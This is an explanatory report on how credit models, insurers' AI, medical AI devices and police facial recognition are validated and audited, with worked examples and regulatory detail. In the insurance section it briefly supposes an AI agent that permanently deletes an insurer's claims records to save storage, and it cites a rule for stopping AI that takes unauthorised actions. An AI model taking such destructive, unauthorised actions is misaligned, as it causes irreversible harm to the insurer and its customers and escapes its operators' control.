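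SR 26-2 is not binding on banks of any size. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. If a bank never validated its mortgage model, an examiner therefore can't object simply because the bank ignored the guidance. The examiner has to show that the omission was unsafe or unsound or broke a law, which is harder to do before the model has caused any losses.

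The agencies made the revision because the same model can be dangerous at one bank and harmless at another. They want each bank to fit its checks to its own risks. This is sensible, since a bank that validates trivial models every year has less time for important ones. But it also leaves each bank to rate its own models, and banks are often tempted to rate the risk too low.

### Three systems in one bank

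Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets uses a machine-learned credit score, a rule-based fraud filter, and a language model that drafts credit memos, which loan officers read before approving a business loan.

The credit score is a model under SR 26-2 because it uses statistics to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. The agencies confirm that the guidance covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic. Since the score affects a large share of the bank's lending, it should get the full set of checks.

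The fraud filter blocks any card payment above $2,000 from a country where the customer has never shopped. It estimates nothing, so it falls outside the definition. This would be a little less clear if the bank's analysts had used a statistical study of past fraud to set the $2,000 limit, because the exclusion covers only rules with no statistical theory behind their "design or use". Either way, the filter can do harm by blocking thousands of honest customers while they are abroad.

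The guidance does not cover the language model because the agencies exclude all generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They also exclude agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human input. Yet if the language model misreads a company's accounts and reports a loss as a profit, a loan officer may approve a loan that the bank will never recover.

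The boundary is even odder if the bank replaces its credit score with a language model that reads applications and estimates each applicant's probability of default. The exposure and purpose, and therefore the materiality, stay the same, but the guidance doesn't cover the new system because of the technology it uses.

### Leaving out the newest systems

The agencies' explanation is that generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving". This has some merit, since the previous guidance lasted 15 years and advice about language models written in 2026 could be out of date within months. Outcomes analysis is also harder to apply to a memo than to a number. A validator can compare a predicted default rate with the actual rate, but there is no single correct memo to compare a draft with.

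A presentation to insurance regulators in August 2026 gives another reason to think the usual checks would not be enough. According to the minutes (NAIC, 2026), Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating agency AM Best described tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI models attempted multi-step cyberattacks. Raising the models' computation limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text they process, improved their performance by 59% without any retraining. A bank could therefore validate a model and later change the risk substantially by giving it more time, better tools or wider permissions, so a useful check would have to cover the whole system, not just the model.

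But the same presentation shows why waiting is risky. The institute, working with the Bank of England, found that the number of servers through which AI agents can make payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. This figure counts available software, so it doesn't show how many banks use it.

The main objection to the exclusion is that it leaves banks without guidance where they most need it. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. Another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, stresses that banks still have to manage these risks. The agencies agree, and in their footnote they tell banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves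 out.

The guidance isn't binding, so the exclusion doesn't relieve the bank in the example of any obligation. But if the bank's model inventory follows the official definition, nobody with the skills to test the language model may be responsible for testing it. The bank can avoid this by listing all three systems in the inventory and ranking them by what could go wrong.

The OCC wrote that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They had also sought views on AI in March 2021, according to regreport.info's *Agencies' RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021). FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026) argues that the exclusion is an opportunity for the industry to influence what comes next, not a retreat by the regulators.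 The agencies had not issued the new request when that article appeared, around the start of May 2026, and it is unclear whether they have since.

### Why an accurate credit model can fail a fair-lending test

A fair-lending test checks for discrimination in credit decisions. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and marital status, but breaking this law can make a model more accurate. If women repaid a certain kind of loan more reliably than men with the same income and debts, a model that used applicants' sex would make better predictions and do well in outcomes analysis, but it would be illegal for a lender to use it.

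Most cases are less obvious, because the model uses inputs related to sex or race rather than sex or race themselves. Suppose a bank gets 8,000 loan applications from a majority group and 2,000 from a minority. The bank's current model passes validation. It predicts that 3% of the approved borrowers in each group will default, and 3% do. A fair-lending analyst then builds an alternative model that leaves out the number of years an applicant has lived at the same address.

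| | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority applicants approved | 4,800 of 8,000 (60%) | 4,650 of 8,000 (58%) |
| Minority applicants approved | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 950 of 2,000 (47.5%) |
| Minority approval rate divided by majority rate | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Defaults among approved borrowers | 168 of 5,600 (3.0%) | 174 of 5,600 (3.1%) |

The analyst first asks whether the approval rates differ, using the same arithmetic as New York's impact ratio. They do, so the analyst asks whether the bank has a legitimate business reason for the model. It has one, since the model predicts defaults well. Finally, the analyst asks whether another model would serve the bank about as well with a smaller gap. The alternative approves 150 more minority applicants and results in six more defaults. If each default costs the bank $10,000, the extra defaults cost about $11 per loan, and a bank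 that knew this would have trouble explaining why it kept the current model.

The validator did nothing wrong, because comparing predictions with outcomes does not identify the alternative. Outcomes analysis is also limited to the people the bank approved, since the bank never learns whether the others would have repaid. If the current model overestimates the risk of many of the 1,200 minority applicants it rejects, perhaps because they have short credit histories, the repayment records won't show the mistake.

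US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race, except for home loans and in a few other cases, so fair-lending analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. New York bans such estimates in its bias audits.

It is also disputed whether an unintended gap in approval rates is illegal. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for this kind of discrimination, known as disparate impact, though some states still enforce their own rules against it. In April 2026 the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance as well as financial soundness. SR 26-2 doesn't discuss discrimination, so a bank can follow all of it without running the comparison in the table.

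### The insurance regulators' four exhibits

Insurance regulators have designed a check that covers both kinds of harm. In the United States the states regulate insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). A working group there has developed a set of questions about insurers' use of AI, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Version 5.0, which the NAIC presented at the end of August 2026, has four exhibits:

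- Exhibit A: the insurer counts its AI systems in each part of the business, from marketing to reinsurance. It also counts the models that directly affect consumers and those that could materially affect its finances, and supplies an inventory.
- Exhibit B: the insurer describes how it governs AI, including the board's role, its oversight of vendors and whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it.
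- Exhibit C: the insurer gives details of its high-risk models, such as their purpose, their limitations, the date of the last test and how it tests for errors and unfair discrimination.
- Exhibit D: the insurer reports which of 24 listed kinds of data its models use, including medical records, driving behaviour, social media, aerial images and race, and which vendors supply them.

A regulator can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only for minor tasks. The purpose is to spend more time on high-risk systems. Unlike the bank regulators, the NAIC's working group includes generative and agentic AI, and Exhibit A has separate columns for them. Imsirovic argued at the August meeting that the level of control should depend on the stakes, whatever the type of AI. An agent that makes narrowly defined changes to policies may need less scrutiny than one that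 pays claims. This is a better principle than the exclusion in SR 26-2, because it would keep the bank's language model under scrutiny for as long as it influences loans.

Risk to consumers and risk to the insurer do not always coincide. Gennady Stolyarov, a regulator from Nevada, compared a chatbot that gives customers false information with an agent that permanently deletes an insurer's claims records to save storage space. The chatbot harms consumers, but an employee can correct what it told them. The insurer might never recover from the loss of its records, and then customers with valid claims would suffer as well.

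The supplement takes its criteria from existing insurance law, such as the rules against unfair trade practices and unfair handling of claims. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* points out that the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. On its own it is a questionnaire, but it contributes to an audit by an independent authority when a regulator uses it in an official examination.

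Its main weakness is that the evidence comes from the insurer. The insurer decides which models count as high-risk, and the regulator may also let it choose the threshold for a material financial effect. Imsirovic said that insurers' most consistent answer to questions about governance was that a person is involved in the process, but that he had seen little documentation. A regulator who only collects completed forms won't find out whether a person has ever changed or stopped a decision. Imsirovic recommended asking for an example.

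### The pilot in 12 states

A pilot of the supplement began in March 2026 and was due to run through September in twelve states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some states used it when examining insurers' finances or treatment of customers, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change the questions, which helped regulators fit the supplement to their own work but will make the results hard to compare. New York's fixed formula for impact ratios was meant to prevent the same problem.

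The law firm Foley & Lardner advised insurers in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* that participation could be mandatory, depending on the state, and that regulators would use their examination powers to keep the answers confidential. Customers therefore won't learn what regulators find out about a particular insurer.

Trade groups opposed the project from early on. Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported that they criticised it heavily around the regulators' meeting in December 2025, when the regulators expected ten insurers to take part. According to NAIC (2026), later revisions needed to clarify, among other things, "materiality" and the difference between an AI programme and a governance programme. If such terms are vague, two insurers with identical models could report different numbers in Exhibit A.

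Version 5.0 addresses some of these complaints. It adds definitions and an instruction that regulators rely on their existing handbooks when choosing which companies to question, and it lets an insurer refer to current answers it has already given to another state. It also covers generalised linear models, a long-established statistical technique that insurers use to set prices. The working group treats them as a form of machine learning, but insurers count them separately, so a regulator can leave them aside and concentrate on newer methods.

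The regulators planned to consider a final version for adoption at their national meeting in November 2026, after two rounds of public comment. It is unclear whether they adopted it. NAIC's *Exposure Document Index* lists a related proposal, which another NAIC working group opened for comment from 16 November to 30 December. The proposal is a framework for regulating the vendors that supply data and models for pricing and underwriting property and casualty insurance. If the states adopt it, regulators could question the companies that build the models, instead of relying on insurers that may not know how the models work.

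Some states want insurers to test their systems as well as describe them. Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination through outside data and models, and its regulator later drafted a rule that would require life insurers to test for racial disparities. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026) reported that Connecticut, one of the pilot states, had proposed ongoing tests of the AI that insurers use to accept customers and handle claims. Insurers there would also need a way to stop an AI system that takes unauthorised actions.

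## Checks on medical AI before approval and after installation

The maker of a medical AI system tests it at a few hospitals and may then sell it to hundreds of others, with different patients, equipment and staff. A bank, by contrast, can usually validate a credit model on the kind of borrowers it will lend to. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the maker's evidence before the system goes on sale. The EU regulates such products under both its AI Act and its medical device law. Hospitals generally don't have to repeat the tests on their own patients.

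The FDA looks mainly at safety and effectiveness. Its review resembles a third-party audit because the agency is independent of both the maker and the hospital and applies legal criteria. But its staff mostly assess tests that the maker designed and ran.

### Which clinical software needs a review

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that helps clinicians make decisions. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the exemption has four conditions:

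- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a published guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and leaves the decision to the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

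FDA can classify similar programs differently. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. A program can avoid review if it turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report, but not if it finds the abnormalities in the scan itself. FDA also doubts that a clinician in an emergency has time to examine the reasons for a recommendation, so it regards an alarm for stroke or sepsis as a device even if the software uses only ordinary medical records.

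FDA loosened its policy in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that offers a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The maker of a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore skip the review, unless the program predicts trouble within the next 24 hours.

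Lawyers at Covington wrote in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision was not a fundamental shift, since FDA kept many of its earlier policies. But the agency relaxed other rules at the same time. The National Law Review reported that FDA would pay less attention to certain wellness products that measure blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation, and that it had not asked for public comment first. According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

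The exemption relies on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. The FDA recommends that makers explain their data, methods and validation results in plain language, but a busy doctor may never read the explanation. The British regulator's doubts about human involvement in recruitment seem to apply here too.

### What the maker shows FDA

Most AI devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device doesn't have to use AI. The De Novo procedure is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices.

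FDA's non-binding draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes the evidence the agency would like to see under all three. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finishing the draft was among FDA's top priorities for the coming 12 months.

The type of test depends on the device's intended use, which includes the patients it is for, the people who will operate it and what they will do with its output. If software measures something that doctors can already measure by an accepted method, the maker may have to show that repeated measurements agree. If it helps radiologists read scans, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which tests the radiologist and the software together by comparing radiologists' performance with and without the software.

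The FDA wants makers to collect test data at several sites and keep the data hidden from the model's developers. It suggests three US sites in different regions may be enough. Makers that use foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States.

They should also break down the results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and brand of equipment. This can reveal gaps between groups and expose false clues in the data. If most of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital, the model may have learned to recognise that hospital's scanner instead of the disease.

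FDA's reviewers see far more than New York's bias auditors do. FDA asks makers to describe each model in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one. It also asks them to set the criteria for success before the study and justify them clinically. This gives FDA a baseline for judging the results, although the maker proposes it. But unless the maker claims a certain level of performance in a subgroup, FDA asks only for a reasonable number of patients from it, which may be too few for a statistically reliable result.

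### Updates under a change control plan

A maker that wants to retrain its model after the review normally needs a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can avoid a new submission by giving FDA a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews along with the device. FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (reissued August 2025).

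In the plan, the maker lists the specific changes it intends to make. For each one, it explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. If an update is on the list and passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it without another review. Otherwise, the maker will probably have to make a new submission.

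In a webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, FDA officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time. Its plan lets the maker retrain the software to make it faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The maker can release a version that is 20% faster and equally accurate to hospitals without another FDA review. But the plan doesn't cover changing the dose of the imaging drug, so if the maker wants doctors to use a different dose, it has to return to FDA for review.

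*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes similar limits for a tool that examines skin lesions. A plan can let the tool work with more smartphones if their cameras are good enough, but it can't add thermal imaging or turn a product for doctors into one for patients. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally.

With such a plan, FDA checks a procedure in advance instead of checking each new version. This is reasonable for narrow changes, but it relies heavily on the test data. A maker that tries ten updates on the same patients may choose one that just happens to work well on those patients, so it matters that FDA asks for test sets that developers can't see.

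Once a device is on sale, the maker must tell FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. These reports are a poor way to detect a model that is slowly getting worse, because a doctor may never learn that the software missed a disease. FDA therefore encourages makers to watch for changes in accuracy, patients, data and users' behaviour. It may require a monitoring plan for a De Novo device or make one a condition of premarket approval, but it generally doesn't require one in a 510(k) submission, which is the usual route to market.

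Generative AI is harder to test in advance because users can ask it almost anything. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper classifies devices by how independently they act and how much harm an error could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supported this approach because the devices range from information tools for patients to systems that can start clinical orders. FDA's paper drew hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, and FDA plans to draft guidance next. FDA is trying to fit generative AI into its existing system, whereas the US bank regulators left it out of theirs.

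### One model on two wards

Even a careful test before sale can't show how well a device will work on a particular ward. Suppose a program raises an alert for 80% of patients who have an infection (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The maker tested it in intensive care, where 20% of patients had the infection. A hospital then installs it on a general ward, where 2% have it.

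| Per 1,000 patients | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the infection | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
| Missed infections | 40 | 4 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 160 of 240 (67%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |

The last row is the positive predictive value. In general:

*positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]*

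Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. The model is equally accurate on both wards, and neither the maker nor the FDA has made a mistake. But nurses on the general ward have to answer about seven alerts to find one infection. False alarms are also a safety problem, because nurses who start ignoring alerts will miss real infections.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity may also change. Patients in intensive care tend to have more obvious symptoms, so the program may miss a larger share of infections on the general ward. The hospital could raise the threshold for an alert to reduce false alarms, but then the program would miss even more infections.

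### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment can save the patient. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, developed a model that warns hospital staff when a patient is at risk. Wong and colleagues (2021) independently tested the first version in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%.

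The researchers used the AUC to measure how well the model ranked patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scoring would give 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers chose, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Of the alerts, 12% were correct.

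Low prevalence accounts for only part of this. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, a model with the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity of the infection example would have been correct in 36% of its alerts. The definition of sepsis may also have contributed, because Epic identified cases from billing codes when it developed the model, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, lists prevalence and case definition among the strong influences on such results.

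Other hospitals got very different results with the first version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. It also criticises the common practice of testing such models using only each patient's highest score. The model scores each patient repeatedly, so the highest score doesn't show how often staff have to respond to an alert.

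Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that it is trained locally and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, well above Michigan's 0.63. But performance varied widely between institutions, and staff received a great many alerts, most of them still false. The researchers advised hospitals to validate the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

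The FDA first authorised an AI tool for sepsis in April 2024, when it let the company Prenosis market its Sepsis ImmunoScore. By then hundreds of hospitals had installed Epic's model. A few hospitals had the researchers and records to test that model, and their tests, rather than a review before sale, revealed its weaknesses.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The sepsis studies compared a model's predictions with patients' diagnoses. A randomised trial can show what happens when clinicians use AI in their normal work. In January, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported such a trial of breast screening in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (The Lancet).

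The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the group without it, with no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in their reading workload. Doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. These are cancers found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, which could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of showing that the AI procedure was no worse.

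A test of the model on old mammograms could have shown how well the risk scores separate women with cancer from women without it, but not how radiologists would react to the scores, how much work the scores would save, or whether replacing most second readings would lead to more missed cancers.

The trial has its own limits. The higher sensitivity is mostly due to 76 additional cancers that radiologists found at screening, some of which might never have harmed the women. Two years of follow-up is too short to show whether AI-supported screening saves lives. The trial tested one AI system in one country, so a hospital elsewhere can't assume it would get the same results.

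### Who checks after installation

The maker of a model may not learn what happened to the patients, while the hospital, which has their records, often knows little about the model. An accreditor, which inspects hospitals against quality standards, could require the hospital to test its software, but would be more likely to check the hospital's procedures than the software's accuracy.

The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with an industry group, the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance advises hospitals to monitor their AI tools and assess them for bias, but it is voluntary.

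In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) report from a 2023 national survey that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those had models from the supplier of their electronic health records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run such tests if they had high profit margins, belonged to a larger health system or had built their own models. The results are self-reported and don't show how thorough the tests were, and practice may have changed since 2023.

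### Local validation in a small hospital

A small hospital may have too few patients, as well as too little money, for a full local study. Suppose a hospital admits 3,000 patients a year and 2% of them, or 60, develop sepsis. If its model catches 48 of those cases, the measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. If six of the 60 patients belong to an ethnic minority, one more missed case among them would lower the sensitivity for that group by 17 percentage points. The hospital would also have to pay clinicians to search the records for cases the model missed.

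Checking the alerts takes much less work, because the hospital only has to look up the patients the model flagged. It can run the model for a few weeks without showing the alerts to staff, then count how many there were and how many were correct. On the general ward in the earlier example, about a hundred alerts would be enough to show that the share of correct alerts was nearer to 14% than to 67%.

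It therefore seems reasonable to expect every hospital to check a model's alerts before relying on them, but not to expect a full study from each one. Small hospitals could combine their records to measure missed cases and bias, or the maker could do this for them. As in New York's bias audits, good results elsewhere in the pooled data can hide a problem at one hospital. But if regulators demanded a full study everywhere, some small hospitals would probably give up tools that help their patients.

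### When accuracy differs between groups

Suppose 900 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority have the same disease. A model detects 738 cases in the majority and 62 in the minority. Its overall sensitivity is 80%, but it misses 38% of the minority patients and 18% of the majority patients. This is a failure of both safety and equal treatment, as in the earlier example of a model that missed more tumours in one ethnic group.

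Such a difference can arise even if the model doesn't use race. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate on darker skin. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding and colleagues (2020) found that when oximeter readings seemed acceptable, blood tests showed dangerously low oxygen about 12% of the time for Black patients and 4% of the time for white patients. A model that relies on these readings may underestimate how ill Black patients are. FDA has not yet finalised its guidance on pulse oximeters, which Taylor lists among the agency's second-tier priorities.

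Fixing the safety problem may not solve the rights problem. The FDA notes that poor performance in a group could make a device unsafe for that group and narrow its intended use. If the maker excludes the minority from the intended use, the model can no longer miss disease in those patients, but they also lose any benefit from it. Lowering the model's sensitivity for the majority to 62% would make it equally accurate for both groups, but another 180 patients would go undiagnosed. To solve both problems, the maker would have to improve the model for the minority and test it on enough minority patients to tell whether the change worked.

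US anti-discrimination law deals with only some of these cases. A 2024 federal rule required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, starting by May 2025, to identify clinical tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A model whose error comes from a pulse oximeter may not use any of these inputs, so a hospital could follow this procedure and still miss the problem unless it compared the model's results for each group.

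## Facial recognition audited for different uses

How often facial recognition is wrong depends on where it is used. Software that almost never makes a mistake when unlocking a phone can make thousands when scanning a crowd.

Facial recognition software compares two pictures of faces and gives them a similarity score. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, which the operator can often adjust. In one-to-one matching, the software checks whether people are who they claim to be, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. In one-to-many matching, it compares one face with a list of faces to find out who someone is. Police do this in two main ways. In retrospective facial recognition, they search a database after a crime for the face in a CCTV still. In live facial recognition, cameras scan a crowd for people on a watchlist.

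### The same error rate in three uses

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. Then:

*expected false matches = faces checked × pictures on the list × false-match rate*

| Use | Comparisons | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger tries to unlock a phone | 1 | 0.00001 |
| An officer searches 19 million police photographs for one face | 19 million | 190 |
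| Cameras compare 50,000 passers-by with a 10,000-person watchlist | 500 million | 5,000 |

The calculation assumes that the error rate is the same for every pair of faces and that errors are independent. The 5,000 false matches would then involve about 4,760 passers-by, because some people would match more than one picture. In reality, error rates vary with age, ethnicity and picture quality, and a few people resemble many others. If the average rate were right, there would still be 5,000 false matches, but they would involve fewer people.

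Police can avoid most of these errors by setting a stricter threshold, but then they miss more of the people they are looking for.

### What an auditor has to check besides the algorithm

An auditor of a phone's face unlock would test whether a photograph or the sleeping owner's face can unlock the phone, and whether the feature works in poor light. The auditor would also check where the phone stores the face data and whether the owner can use a passcode instead. The legal basis is usually simple, because the owner chose to turn the feature on.

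For a database search, the auditor has to check how clear the crime-scene pictures are, how many candidates the software returns, and whether the police may lawfully keep every photograph in the database. The Police National Database, which all UK forces can search, holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator and an investigator must each look at a possible match, and they must find other evidence before acting on it. An auditor could check a sample of cases to see whether they followed these rules and how often they rejected the software's suggestions.

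Live recognition affects everyone who walks past, so the auditor also has to examine where the police put the cameras, how they inform the public and what officers do just after an alert. The watchlist needs particular attention. Essex Police allow it to include suspects, people wanted by the courts, people likely to breach bail conditions, missing people at increased risk, and anyone who presents a risk of harm to themselves or others. That last category could cover many people. The force's policy is to list someone only when strictly necessary and when less intrusive methods have failed, so an auditor could pick names from the list and ask what officers had tried first.

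### Testing live recognition in London and Cardiff

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, has tested several police systems. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports NPL's test of the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers, mostly acting extras and police cadets, walked through the crowds at five live deployments. NPL later ran the video against a list of about 178,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. It then scaled down the false-alert rates to match the smaller lists that police use.

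At the default threshold of 0.60, the software recognised volunteers on the list 89% of the time. With a 10,000-picture watchlist, it would raise a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000, or about eight in a crowd of 50,000. That is one error per 60 million comparisons, a rate 600 times lower than in the example. If 20 people on the watchlist were in that crowd, the software would find about 18 of them, but nearly a third of its alerts would still be wrong.

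The threshold also affected fairness. At 0.60, seven volunteers set off false alerts. None was white, although 42% of all the volunteers were. The laboratory judged the numbers too small for this difference to be statistically significant. At 0.56, the number of volunteers who set off false alerts rose to 33, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three white, and the difference was significant. At 0.64, there were no false alerts, but the software missed more of the people on the list.

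The laboratory treats a system as equitable if differences between groups are absent, not statistically significant or too small to matter in use. Relying on statistical significance makes it easier for a system to pass a small test. The software recognised Black women 83% of the time and the other groups 90%, but the difference just missed the 0.05 cut-off for significance (p = 0.051).

Some of the errors had little to do with the algorithm. On the busiest day, the software recognised 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. An audit that used only portrait photographs would not have revealed this difference.

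The Metropolitan Police have had better results in use. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and puts the false-alert rate at 0.0003%, or about one in 330,000 faces. The laboratory's rate is imprecise because it is based on false matches to only seven people. The police figure depends on officers noticing mistakes, and it doesn't show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised.

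### Testing the national database search

In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of the older software behind the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reused photographs of 401 of the volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 99.9% of the searches for people who were in the database, but it also returns candidates, all of them wrong, when the person isn't there.

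The table gives the results with a threshold. The last four columns show how often a search for someone who was not in the database produced at least one false match.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match: white | False match: Asian | False match: Black | False match: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
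| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so the figure for all Black people hides how much higher the rate was for Black women. Separate ratios for sex and race can hide similar differences in New York's bias audits. At 0.90, the software falsely matched nobody, but it found 98% of the Asian people it should have found, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

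A false match in such a search affects the person in the database, who may become a suspect without knowing about the search. This person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the searched picture, so how often each group is falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches when the laboratory searched equally for all groups, but 9% when it weighted the searches to reflect police arrests.

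The Home Office hasn't named the threshold that police use, but says that searches at that threshold find the right person over 99% of the time. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the gaps between groups were large. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces knew the system was biased but successfully pressed to use it because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

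The real search is also harder than the test, because the volunteers' pictures were mostly clear and the real database is about 100 times as large as the test database. By the scaling rule in Mansfield's report, the overall false-match rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise from 0.2% to roughly 20% if the larger database had the same mix of people.

The Home Office responds that human checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person, but the laboratory didn't test those checks. The Home Office has also bought new software, which it says can run without significant differences between groups, and has asked the police inspectorate to look into the matter. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

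### What the data protection regulator examined

The ICO has audited police forces as well as the recruitment suppliers. In its first police audit, of two Welsh forces, it checked whether their use of facial recognition was necessary and proportionate, whether the design was fair and accurate enough, and whether the whole process complied with data protection law. According to the ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025), the auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations. They gave both live and retrospective use the top rating, "high" assurance. The main faults were documents that needed more regular review and inconsistent records of how long the forces kept data.

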